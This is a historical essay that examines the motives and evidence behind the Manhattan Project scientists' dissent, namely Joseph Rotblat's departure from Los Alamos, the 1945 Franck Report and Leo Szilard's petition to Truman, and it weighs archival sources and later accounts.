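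Rotblat's article also makes his change of direction look more abrupt than it was. He wrote that work on the bomb made him want to decide for himself how others applied his research, and that he therefore turned it entirely to medicine. The change took about five years. He was Director of Research in Nuclear Physics at Liverpool from 1945, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *University of Liverpool papers, 1936*, and did not leave until 1949. During those years, Finney reports, he took on much of the planning for a large new particle accelerator and chaired a panel under the government's Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy. Wellerstein reports Brown as saying that Rotblat also kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. None of this was bomb-making, and he had begun to campaign by 1946.

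### The personal reasons he left out

*The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". The complications include his missing wife, his foreign passport and a job in Liverpool.

Rotblat had come to England in 1939 without his wife, Tola Gryn, because he could not afford to support them both. He went back for her that August. She was recovering from appendicitis, and her doctors persuaded him she was not fit to travel, so he returned alone on the last train the Germans let through Berlin. The last letter he received from her was from that December, and his attempts to get her out through Denmark, Belgium and Italy all failed. He learned only in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her. According to his brother-in-law's letter, she died at Belzec, though the Churchill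 Archives Centre's *The Papers of Professor Sir Joseph Rotblat* gives Majdanek. When he left Los Alamos he did not know whether she was alive, and the Red Army had already taken eastern Poland. He could look for her more easily from Britain than from a fenced laboratory. He told Sherwin that the cover story was partly true.

Rotblat's Polish citizenship was also an obstacle, because the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill allowed only British subjects into the British team. The government naturalised other émigré physicists very quickly. In 1943 Rotblat learned that it planned to do the same for him, when a policeman came to his lodgings to process an application he had never made. He refused because he meant to go home and rebuild physics in Poland. Chadwick then persuaded Groves to make an exception. Groves had reason to dislike the exception, since a scientist who returned to Poland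 after the war would take his knowledge of the bomb with him.

Brown argues, according to Wellerstein, that Rotblat lost his place because of a quarrel about other foreign scientists. French scientists who had worked with the British in Canada wanted to go back to liberated Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves objected, and the quarrel reached the British and American governments. This gave Chadwick a reason to remove people who were not British from his mission, and on this view Rotblat was "actually pushed out".

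The dates count against the strongest form of this claim. Wellerstein puts the start of the French trouble in December 1944, so it cannot have prompted Rotblat's request to leave if he heard about Germany in October and asked a few days later. It could easily have made Chadwick and Groves readier to grant the request. Rotblat also remembered Chadwick as unhappy about the request and afraid of unpleasantness with the Americans, which would be odd if Chadwick wanted him gone. But the October date and Chadwick's displeasure both come from Rotblat's own account.

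Chadwick's letters give a different impression of his attitude. Brown reports that he saw "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return, because nobody then in England had wider experience of cyclotrons, the machines that accelerate particles for nuclear research. He wanted Rotblat to revive the Liverpool department and collate the data that British scientists brought home from America. This does not show that he suggested the move, since managers who lose an argument with a valued colleague often find advantages in the result, particularly when they have to justify it to others. Most likely, Rotblat asked, Chadwick resisted, and the needs of Liverpool and the French quarrel then made it easier for Chadwick to agree.

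The timing helps only a little in choosing between the motives. Tola had been missing for five years and Rotblat had been a Polish citizen all along, so neither fact alone explains why he left that winter. The news about Germany does explain it, but the Soviet advance into Poland was also recent and gave him a new reason to be in Europe. Suppose, for illustration, that among men with a missing wife, an awkward passport and a job waiting at home, three in ten of those who did not object to the bomb would have left by Christmas, and six in ten of those who did. The likelihood ratio is then 2, compared with 10 in the earlier example of an organisation that few people leave without an objection. Rotblat's personal motives are compatible with a real objection, but they make his departure alone much weaker evidence of one.

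Letters from 1944 could strengthen the case that Rotblat left because of Germany. The surviving correspondence with Chadwick in Rotblat's own archive begins in February 1945, after he had left, but The National Archives' *Rotblat, Joseph, (1908-2005), Knight, physicist and peace campaigner* points to letters between them from 1943 to 1945. A note giving Germany as his reason, written before he had any audience for it, would be stronger evidence than all the later interviews.

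### Whether he was the only one

British Pugwash's *The Life and Work of Prof Joseph Rotblat* calls Rotblat "the only wartime scientist to walk away from the project for moral reasons". Jeremy Bernstein wrote that he was the only one "as far as I know". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History makes the claim without qualification on its interview page, but says in its profile of Rotblat that he left "ostensibly" on grounds of conscience.

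Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos before the bomb was ready and to have given a moral reason for it afterwards. The broader claim that he was the only one to leave the project on moral grounds is hard to defend, because the Army hid his reason and could have hidden other people's. Had he died before 1985, historians might have recorded that he went home out of worry for his wife. Staff left the project's sites for many stated reasons, and nobody can now establish all their motives. The claim also covers only people who joined and then left, whereas leading physicists such as Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to take part at all, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*.

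### What leaving cost him

Only the hardships that Rotblat could foresee in 1944 can have tested his resolve to leave Los Alamos, but admirers tend to count everything he suffered over the next half century as part of his sacrifice.

| Cost | When it fell | Could he foresee it when he asked to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing his place in the laboratory | December 1944 | Yes |
| Friction with Chadwick and the Americans | Late 1944 | Yes, and Chadwick warned him of it |
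| Suspicion of spying | After his request and before he sailed | Probably not, though he knew the security rule he had broken |
| Losing the box of papers | December 1944 | No |
| A bar on entering the United States | Until 1964 | No, though the dossier gave him a hint before he sailed |
| Exclusion from the Royal Society | Until 1995 | No |

Rotblat could foresee little harm to his career from leaving. He recalled that some colleagues agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their futures. He went home with the support of a Nobel laureate who thought highly of him, and became a director of research within about a year.

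The suspicion of spying was much more serious. According to Bernstein's report, security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, a detail missing from the 1985 article. He was still under suspicion in 1950, when the FBI traced his Santa Fe friend to California to ask about a story that he had left her a blank cheque to finance a communist cell. She denied it. The cheque, which was never cashed, was to pay for goods he could not get in wartime Britain. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. Rotblat knew about the dossier before he sailed, so his decision to go ahead is some evidence of resolve, although withdrawing his request at that stage would hardly have regained the Army's trust.

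Rotblat's late election to the Royal Society had little to do with Los Alamos. When he applied in 1949 for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, Chadwick tried to keep him in nuclear physics. As a last attempt, he told Rotblat that he was close to election as a fellow but would never be elected if he took the post. "He was right," Rotblat told Brown in 1994. Brown mentioned this to the historian Lorna Arnold, who took it up with the physicist Rudolf Peierls, and the society elected Rotblat the next year, when he was 86. His move to medical physics had delayed his election. He made that move despite an explicit warning, which he did not have in 1944, and this shows how much the later choice meant to him.

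### What the exit expressed, and who could read it

By his own account, Rotblat left because the reason for the bomb had gone. He also said that he had taken months to find a justification for working on it at all, which suggests that he thought such work was wrong without a strong enough reason. On this reading, deterrence justified the work while Germany might get a bomb, and once that danger had passed, he had to stop. The loss of purpose alone probably doesn't explain his decision, since most people whose work loses its original purpose do not give it up in the middle of a war.

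On this reading, he left because of a conditional moral belief and had not yet rejected deterrence itself. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he concluded only after the war that the deterrence argument had been false from the start, because Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences. Groves's remark and Bohr's warnings gave him other worries, about the Soviet Union and an arms race. These made him unhappier at Los Alamos but did not by themselves make him leave.

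Few people could have learned Rotblat's reasons from his departure. He gave them to Chadwick, who did not share his politics, and to de Silva, who had a dossier alleging that he wanted to leave in order to spy. Rotblat thought de Silva did not wholly trust him even after dropping the charge. Rotblat said goodbye to Oppenheimer, and the rest of the laboratory heard only the cover story.

Rotblat left in silence, so he cannot have been seeking praise in 1944. He told Sherwin that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about his departure, and that he wrote the article only because John Holdren, one of the *Bulletin*'s editors, would not do something Rotblat wanted unless he wrote it. By then, though, Rotblat had been a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons for decades, and a simple story of leaving for reasons of conscience suited that cause.

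### The campaigner and the man of 1944

Rotblat's later life is the best evidence that his opposition to nuclear weapons was sincere. Brown writes that the news of Hiroshima deepened his despair over Tola, and that he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave academic nuclear physics for medical physics. He proposed a moratorium on nuclear research. According to Underwood, the harshest opposition came from left-wing physicists such as Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, who objected that it would leave the United States with a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviets had them too. Rotblat helped to found the Atomic Scientists' Association in 1946 and organised the Atom Train, an exhibition about nuclear energy that toured Britain in 1947 and 1948.

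In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll, code-named Bravo, covered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat explained the new weapon to British television viewers, then met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust. Rotblat worked out from the analysis that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which meant far more fallout than the authorities had admitted. He published his findings despite official opposition, just as the British cabinet was secretly deciding to build its own hydrogen bomb.

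The television programme had impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In July 1955 Russell issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which urged governments to recognise the danger of nuclear war and settle their disputes peacefully. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Rotblat was the youngest of the eleven signatories, and Russell relied on him to answer reporters' questions. The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for one in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The meeting became a series that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat was its secretary-general until 1973 and its president from 1988 to 1997, and he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

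In the 1950s, opponents accused Rotblat and Pugwash of being "dupes of Soviet propaganda or worse", as Sandra Ionno Butcher recalled in British Pugwash's *The launch of Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012). British officials at first saw the meetings as Communist fronts, though by the early 1960s the Foreign Office had come to approve of them. Rotblat kept up this work for half a century, which suggests that he cared about the bomb.

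Rotblat's later campaigning against nuclear weapons is weak evidence of why he left Los Alamos. Between his departure and his first campaign, Hiroshima and Nagasaki were destroyed and he learned that his wife had been murdered, and either could have turned a homesick physicist into an activist. Some of those he met again at Pugwash had stayed on the Manhattan Project and become alarmed later. His campaigning therefore does little to show whether he left over the bomb or left for his family and formed his views afterwards. It does make it less likely that he invented the objection, because the motive he claimed for 1944 fits how he behaved when he was free to act openly.

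In the 1985 article, Rotblat also wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. This admission makes the article more credible, because he would have had little reason to include it if he were trying to improve his reputation. It also agrees with the conditional belief that his departure seems to have expressed.

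## The Franck Report

Franck and his colleagues gave their reasons in June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, in a document that the US National Archives still holds. What they argued is therefore much easier to establish than what Rotblat did, since he gave his reasons 40 years after he left. However, they were trying to persuade the Secretary of War and may have left out reasons that he would have dismissed.

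### Who wrote it

Besides Franck, the committee's members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Seaborg had helped discover plutonium, and Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Rabinowitch, who had worked with Franck on other research, did most of the writing.

The Franck committee did its work after the Interim Committee met on 31 May and 1 June. Arthur Compton then briefed his staff in Chicago, but accounts differ on what he told them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he reported the conclusion that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that he told senior staff about the Interim Committee but seems not to have told them what it would advise. The Franck Report fits Byers's account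 better, because Franck and his colleagues welcomed the Interim Committee as a sign that the government recognised the problem and treated the use of the bomb as an open question. They may not have known that the Interim Committee had already recommended what they were objecting to.

Franck wrote a first draft on 5 June, according to von Hippel (2010), a Princeton physicist and Franck's grandson. The next day Compton appointed six panels of Met Lab scientists to consider what nuclear energy would mean after the war, and put Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions. The panel finished on 11 June.

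### The argument, step by step

Franck and his six colleagues began by explaining why physicists were writing about politics. They claimed no authority on national policy, but they knew of "a grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind. Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, but the seven thought they could not, because this danger was much greater and science could offer no adequate defence against it.

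The Franck Report then argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists knew almost as much as the Americans did, the French would catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the basic facts in 1940. After the war, the project's scientists would scatter to colleges across the country. The United States could not monopolize uranium either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had some too, and the Soviet Union was so large that it very likely had some.

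The Franck Report also argued that a bigger arsenal would not keep Americans safe. An enemy could hide bombs in every major city and set them off together, and fear of being outgunned might tempt him to do so. The committee estimated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy the industry and most of the population across at least 500 square miles, and that destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would be enough to stagger the country. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee saw was to disperse industry and the population of the big cities so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking, which it admitted would be extremely difficult.

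The Franck Report therefore considered an agreement to control nuclear weapons essential, and saw lack of trust as the obstacle. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee noted that the United States held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan. It proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it if other countries would join in supervising it.

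This advice was for readers who thought an agreement possible. For those who did not, the committee argued that the United States should delay even a demonstration. An arms race would then be inevitable, and the longer other countries had to rely on guesswork, the further ahead the Americans would be when it started. The committee said this argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". The one objection it saw was that Congress and the public might not pay to further develop a weapon they had never seen.

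The Franck Report also outlined two ways of enforcing an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate enough material for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and account for every pound mined.

The Franck Report argues mainly from predictions about how governments would behave. It calls the bomb an "indiscriminate method of wholesale destruction of civilian life", but in a sentence about whether the American public would approve of using it. The seven committee members may have emphasized predictions about governments because they thought Stimson would listen to them. They may also have agreed more easily about the arms race than about the morality of bombing cities.

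### How the predictions turned out

| Forecast of June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other nations overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| They draw even in eight to ten years | In 1956 the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth of the American one |
| The race begins in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration | Stalin gave his programme top priority after Hiroshima |
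| In ten years, a bomb may equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The Trinity test did so about five weeks later, and the Bravo test of 1954 was some 750 times as powerful |
| Americans will back every attempt to make use of the bomb impossible | By the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 warheads |

The committee correctly predicted how soon the Soviets would have a bomb. It was wrong about how soon they would have as many as the United States, though it had made that forecast conditional on continued American effort. It also badly underestimated how powerful the weapons would become, perhaps because Los Alamos, which designed them, did not share its estimates with Chicago.

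The archival original of the Franck Report puts the 20,000-ton bomb "ten years hence". A later published version says bombs may already have that power "at present", so its readers can easily miss the error. The original also expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. The later version omits this doubt, which must have looked embarrassing once Japan had surrendered days after Nagasaki. These changes, whoever made them, make the committee look more far-sighted than it was. The later version also corrects the area of the United States, which the original gave as six million square miles, twice the true figure.

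Nobody can test the report's most important prediction, that a demonstration would have made an agreement more likely. The historian David Holloway, whom von Hippel quotes, argues that nothing the Americans did could have persuaded Stalin not to build a bomb. Von Hippel accepts that Hiroshima gave the arms race the flying start that Franck feared, but thinks it an open question whether the later build-up had to go so far. The argument for delay was weaker than the committee knew, because Stalin had started a weapons programme in 1943 on the basis of intelligence about the American and British work.

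### What happened to the report in Washington

Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. An aide told Franck that Stimson was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says this was untrue, but von Hippel repeats it as fact. The three men left the report with an assistant, and nobody is certain that Stimson read it.

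Compton added a covering note. He complained that the committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb would probably save, or that if the bomb stayed unused, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what another war would bring. Byers thinks that he meant to blunt the report's effect and that both complaints were mistaken. She is right about the first, because the report twice discusses saving American lives and argues that other considerations might outweigh it. The second is unfair as a criticism of the proposed demonstration, which would itself have been a warning, but fairer as a criticism of the alternative, keeping the bomb secret as long as possible.

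Compton also told Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter and reply within a few days. He had criticised the report when he delivered it, and as a member of the panel he then helped to judge it. The panel also had a narrower question to answer. According to von Hippel, the Interim Committee had asked on 31 May whether any demonstration was likely to end the war without an attack on a live target.

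Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a two-page report that Oppenheimer signed for the panel. They reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use it at once to save American lives, and thought this would also improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel was closer to the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

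The panel also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. Historians quote this part of the reply much less often, but it shares the Chicago committee's concern with trust between countries. The four members ended by disclaiming any special competence in political and military problems, much as Franck and his colleagues had done at the start. Both groups of scientists knew how destructive the bomb was and worried about what would follow the war, yet they reached opposite conclusions about Japan, so belief in the danger was evidently not enough to decide the question. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) criticizes the question itself for leaving out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

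On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee decided that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Truman should mention to the allies in July that his country was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, which was much less than the panel had suggested telling them. Neither the committee nor the panel seriously considered the proposals for international control, according to Vaynman (2005) in *Nuclear Time Capsule*. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

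### Whether the committee opposed using the bomb

Five days after the meeting, George Harrison told Stimson in a memorandum that the Chicago scientists rejected using the bomb "against any enemy country at this time". Kirstein, in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this inaccurate. He argues that Compton started the myth that the scientists opposed using the bomb unconditionally, and that historians continued it by omitting the conditional passages from their reprints. He considers the report's arguments tactical rather than ethical, and the protesters' challenge to official policy modest.

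He is right that the committee's opposition was conditional. Its conditions were a demonstration and the approval of the United Nations and the American public, and it also mentioned a possible ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a region. He quotes the report as saying the weapon "might perhaps be used", but the archival copy reads "could be used", which supports his point even better.

But these conditions would have been very hard to meet in the summer of 1945. The American public could not approve of an attack with a weapon it did not know existed, and the members of the United Nations would have needed to see the demonstration and then agree. Following this advice would almost certainly have ruled out bombing Hiroshima on 6 August, so Harrison's "at this time" was a reasonable summary, even if he left out the conditions. Kirstein's description of the protest as modest also overlooks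 the argument for delay, under which the United States would have kept the bomb secret for several years.

*A Confusion of Signals* (Villa, 1975) discusses Franck and the Chicago scientists, whose advice reached Stimson's office in a confused form. Franck's committee had recommended demonstrating the bomb if international control was possible and keeping it secret if not. Compton attached a note about what he thought the committee had overlooked, and Harrison reduced all of it to one sentence.

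### What the authors risked

The seven signatories risked very little by writing through official channels. Their director had appointed them and went with Franck to deliver the report in Washington, and its intended readers were officials entitled to see it. Army security might have taken an interest in Franck and Szilard, both émigrés. Seaborg later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission for ten years, so signing evidently did not ruin his career. In terms of Spence's model, signing carried too little risk to distinguish people who objected from people who did not.

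On the other hand, an insincere author had little to gain. The report was secret, so nobody outside would admire him for it, and its main recommendation contradicted his director's view. The report's existence is almost no evidence of sincerity, since any panel Compton appointed would have produced one. The recommendation on Japan is better evidence, because Compton had asked about the implications of nuclear energy after the war, and a member content with the military plans could have written only about uranium controls.

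The Franck Report is better evidence of what the seven believed as a group than of what each believed individually. Rabinowitch later wrote that the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan was due to Franck and Szilard, so Hughes, Nickson, Seaborg and Stearns may have cared more about the rest of the report. Even Szilard, at least later, had doubts about its central proposal, a demonstration of the bomb. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, he said he did not believe that "staging a demonstration was the real issue", because ending a war by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as ending it by using violence. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

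Stimson also had reason for caution because people who want more restraint than their reader does have an incentive to exaggerate. The Franck committee's forecast was at the short end of the estimates industrialists had given the Interim Committee.

### Spare time and the laboratory's future

Several historians have attributed the protest to circumstances at the Met Lab, where scientists had time to think and had cause to worry about the future of their laboratory and field. In *Roots of Dissent* (1995), an article on the report's origins, Matt Price looks for the source of the protest in conditions peculiar to Chicago.

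*Nucleonics* (Eilbert, 2025), a University of Chicago master's thesis, describes what the staff hoped for. In July 1944 the metallurgist Zay Jeffries proposed a study of the future of "nucleonics", a new word for nuclear science and technology, and his committee gave Compton its prospectus that November. Its members expected a boom in research and industry, and argued about who should control it. Some wanted companies to take a full part, while others feared the project's industrial contractors were seeking monopolies. The physicist Lothar Nordheim thought that after the war scientists would be the only group with "real information and no direct bias". He wanted them to oversee nuclear research, with generous government funding and no compartmentalisation for basic science.

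The Franck Report shows traces of the same hopes. The committee wanted controls that left as much freedom as possible for peaceful nuclear work, and suggested turning the project's plants over to power production. A sceptic could read the whole document as an underemployed laboratory's bid for influence over its own field.

However, the committee's advice did not consistently serve its members' professional interest in nuclear science. Bombing a city would have been the best advertisement for the field, and the seven members knew that public funding might end without some display of the weapon. They still argued for keeping it secret if an international agreement on control was unlikely. They also called uranium rationing perhaps the simplest form of control, though it would have made nuclear power impossible. Spare time better explains why the protest came from Chicago than why the scientists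 there held their views.

Eilbert also warns that the archives tend to make the protest look like a matter of individual conscience. The university's copy of the report is among Franck's personal papers, where private and professional documents are mixed. Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard early history of the scientists' movement, had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and left notes in Franck's files on who wrote what. About 90 per cent of the Met Lab's scientists joined the movement's Chicago organisation after the war, and they and their friends had a large part in deciding what later historians would find.

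### Franck before 1945

When Compton recruited Franck after Pearl Harbor, Franck agreed on the condition that, if the United States was the first to have a bomb ready, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Von Hippel takes this from Smith's history. If it is accurate, Franck was already concerned about the bomb's use when the Met Lab was at its busiest, so neither idleness nor fear for the laboratory's future can explain that concern. He later went to Washington to try to have the promise kept, but he reached only an assistant.

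In the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber recruited Franck to the German project to release chlorine gas against the Allied lines. Franck later tested gas masks at Haber's institute in Berlin, where the researchers used themselves as subjects in a room full of poison gas. The first chlorine attack started an arms race in gas but did not win Germany the war. Von Hippel suggests that Franck's experience with gas may have made him more alert to the ethical and political problems of the bomb. This is plausible, but von Hippel quotes nothing from Franck to confirm it.

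In April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish professors but exempted war veterans, so Franck could have kept his chair at Göttingen. He resigned publicly in protest instead, and 42 lecturers at the university signed a letter comparing his resignation to sabotage. He left Germany that autumn. His resignation is not evidence of what he thought about nuclear weapons, but it makes it hard to believe that he would sign an objection he did not believe in.

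In February 1946 Franck wrote to his old friend Max Born that he hated politics and publicity, and would be content if "only my conscience would not force me to take a stand". The letter was private, and by then Franck had nothing to gain from Born by claiming to be reluctant.

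## The Szilard petition

By July 1945 Szilard no longer expected to change the government's mind. Gest (2001), a chemist who worked at Oak Ridge, writes in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Szilard guessed a test was near when the authorities suddenly forbade telephone calls to Los Alamos. He decided that the scientists should at least go on record against bombing Japanese cities, and drafted a petition to Truman. He later rewrote it in milder terms, so signers of different drafts did not endorse quite the same statement.

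### The two drafts

At the Met Lab, 59 people signed the draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945). Szilard rewrote it to broaden support and never submitted the draft. He and 69 others signed the final petition of 17 July. In both versions, Szilard first tells Truman that the decision is his and that the fear of an atomic attack on the United States, which had justified the work, has passed, but the texts differ after that.

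| Subject | Draft of 3 July | Final petition of 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| What may be effective | "the destruction of Japanese cities" | "attacks by atomic bombs" |
| When an attack is unjustified | In the present circumstances, at least until Japan has heard the terms and had a chance to surrender | Until Japan has heard the terms in detail and had a chance to surrender |
| If Japan still refuses | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The United States might have to use the bomb, after weighing its moral responsibilities |
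| The weapon itself | "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" | Omitted |
| American bombing so far | The same methods that Americans condemned when Germany bombed England | Omitted |
| The precedent | The first nation to use the bomb may open an era of devastation | The same |
| Rival powers | Omitted | Uncontrolled bombs would endanger American cities, and the American lead brings an obligation of restraint |
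| Request to Truman | Rule out the bomb "in the present phase of the war" | Rule out the bomb unless Japan knows the terms and has refused them, then weigh the moral responsibilities |

Kirstein thinks that Szilard changed the tone of the petition but not the substance, since both drafts left room for using the bomb if Japan refused the terms. This is true of the middle of the 3 July draft, but its last paragraph, which contained the request to Truman, made no such exception. A Japanese refusal would have led to a re-examination under that draft, whereas it would have lifted the ban under the final petition. Eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge evidently thought the ending mattered, since on 13 July they endorsed the 3 July draft except for its last paragraph, which they replaced with their own. Theirs called for a convincing warning about a new weapon and for sharing the responsibility with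 America's allies.

Kirstein also presents the remark about "new means of destruction" as a milder substitute for the sentence on annihilating cities, but Szilard had already used that remark on 3 July. In the later version, he removed a moral criticism of American bombing and added a passage on rival powers that warned about American safety.

The final petition was easier for a supporter of the war to sign than the 3 July draft. Signing the draft meant agreeing, in wartime, that American airmen were doing to Japan what the Germans had done to England, while the final petition called for Japan to hear the surrender terms before the United States used atomic bombs. The Allies published terms in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. A signer could have thought that the government had met the condition by 6 August, though the declaration included nothing about the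 emperor's future or the atomic bomb.

Suppose 100 people read both drafts. Twenty oppose any use of the bomb on Japan, 40 oppose using it only if Japan has not heard the terms, and 40 have no objection. If 18, 12 and 2 people from these groups sign the harsher draft, 56% of its 32 signers oppose any use. If 18, 28 and 6 sign the milder draft, 35% of its 52 signers do. Nearly all the signers of either draft object to at least some uses of the bomb (94% and 88%), but a signature on the milder draft is much weaker evidence that the signer opposes any use.

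The number of signatures rose modestly, from 59 on the 3 July draft to 70 on the final version. The gain may have been slightly larger, since Szilard later recalled only about 53 signatures on the earlier draft, but by either count most of his final support did not depend on the softer wording.

### The case against silence

On 4 July 1945 Szilard sent copies of the first draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he admitted that the petition had little chance of influencing events, but he thought it important for a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" with a moral objection (Szilard, 1945). He explained that he had left out arguments from expediency because they could be made on both sides and needed more analysis than a short petition allowed.

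Many people, he went on, blamed individual Germans for not protesting against what Germany did during the war. Szilard hardly accepted the defense that protest would have been useless, even though those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting. The scientists risked only the "displeasure" of those in charge of the project. He argued that they also had a responsibility other citizens lacked, because the public did not know there was a choice to make.

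In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), which his wife edited from taped interviews, Szilard traced this view back to Berlin. He had noticed that Germans who might have opposed something asked what good opposing it would do, and decided they would lose their influence for nothing. He concluded in 1931 that Hitler would come to power because nobody would resist. Szilard gave at least some of these interviews around 1960, so the letter is better evidence of what he thought during the war than the memoir is.

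The letter also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Szilard told recipients that signing carried very little risk, and compared those who kept quiet to Germans who had failed to protest. An indifferent person might well have signed to avoid the comparison. He also asked recipients to offer the petition to every member of their groups, so some people may have received it from their supervisor.

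Szilard had little reason to exaggerate to sway the decision, because he didn't expect to sway it. But he did have posterity in mind. The editors say in *Reminiscences* that he kept the documents he thought important in folders marked "History".

### Who signed in Chicago

Szilard's biographer Gene Dannen has added job titles to the names on Szilard's petition, mostly from two lists in the Army's file. The signers came from every level of the laboratory:

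- 22 were junior chemists or physicists, research assistants, a technician, or a "computer", meaning a person who did calculations.
- 16 were research associates or held titles such as associate chemist.
- 16 had plain titles such as physicist, biologist or metallurgist.
- 9 were more senior, among them an assistant director of the laboratory, the director of the biology division and Szilard, the chief physicist.
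- The other 7 were a consultant, a doctor, an Army sergeant and four people whose jobs Dannen could not identify.

The titles understate the standing of some signers. The list gives Eugene Wigner, a leading theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, simply as "physicist". At least a dozen signers worked in biology or health, and probably knew more about radiation's effects on the body than about the bomb's design. Ten were women. Two belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers, so they were subject to military discipline as well as the laboratory's rules.

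Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and Nickson signed the petition. The other five had already protested in the committee's report, so their not signing does not mean they had come to favour an attack without warning. Nor can we assume that the many other people at the Met Lab who did not sign favoured one.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where 67 people signed a text of their own. They wrote that the bomb placed a special moral obligation on the United States, and asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power to Japan before using it without restriction. Szilard had not asked for a demonstration in either draft of his petition. Gest, one of the 67, remembered signing the Szilard petition, and his memoir's title reflects this, but the page he obtained from the National Archives shows his name under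 the Oak Ridge text. He thought that all the versions carried essentially the same message.

According to Peter Wyden's book *Day One*, which Gest quotes, many more people were ready to sign when the military stopped the petition, and a colonel "bawled out" Wigner. The officers objected that the text implied the bomb was nearly ready.

Some Oak Ridge scientists were also hostile to the petition. George Parker and D. S. Ballantine wrote a counter-petition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. In a separate letter to Arthur Compton, Parker argued for using the bomb without warning, partly because he thought a display of its power would help to tame the Soviet Union. Ballantine supported bombing Japan but doubted that Americans could keep the bomb to themselves. In September he signed another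 petition, which criticised Groves for claiming that an American nuclear monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war.

Szilard asked Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Teller did not, so nobody there signed it. Teller later told the interviewer Stephen Sanger that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply political pressure. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Teller was "ashamed" of having given way. His letter refusing Szilard's request had instead defended using the bomb in combat.

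Teller's letter is better evidence because he wrote it before Hiroshima became controversial. Gest also cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who held that Teller and Oppenheimer never really disagreed. But Teller may have talked to Oppenheimer before writing the letter, and he knew that censors read the mail. Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer had ruled against circulating the petition. Gest found only that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller from circulating it, which had the same effect. The chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition at Los Alamos and thought it a good idea, though she felt that the military had already decided. She had no petition to sign, so the absence of her name doesn't show that she opposed it.

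### How many people signed

The figures in circulation differ mainly because authors have counted different sheets.

| Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| 12 | One sheet of the final petition, with Szilard's name on it |
| 67 (Chicago) | Szilard's own total when he handed the petition over |
| 68 | The copy that Szilard got back in 1957 |
| 70 | Every name on the nine sheets of the final petition, including Szilard's |
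| 67 (Oak Ridge) | The petition that Gest signed |
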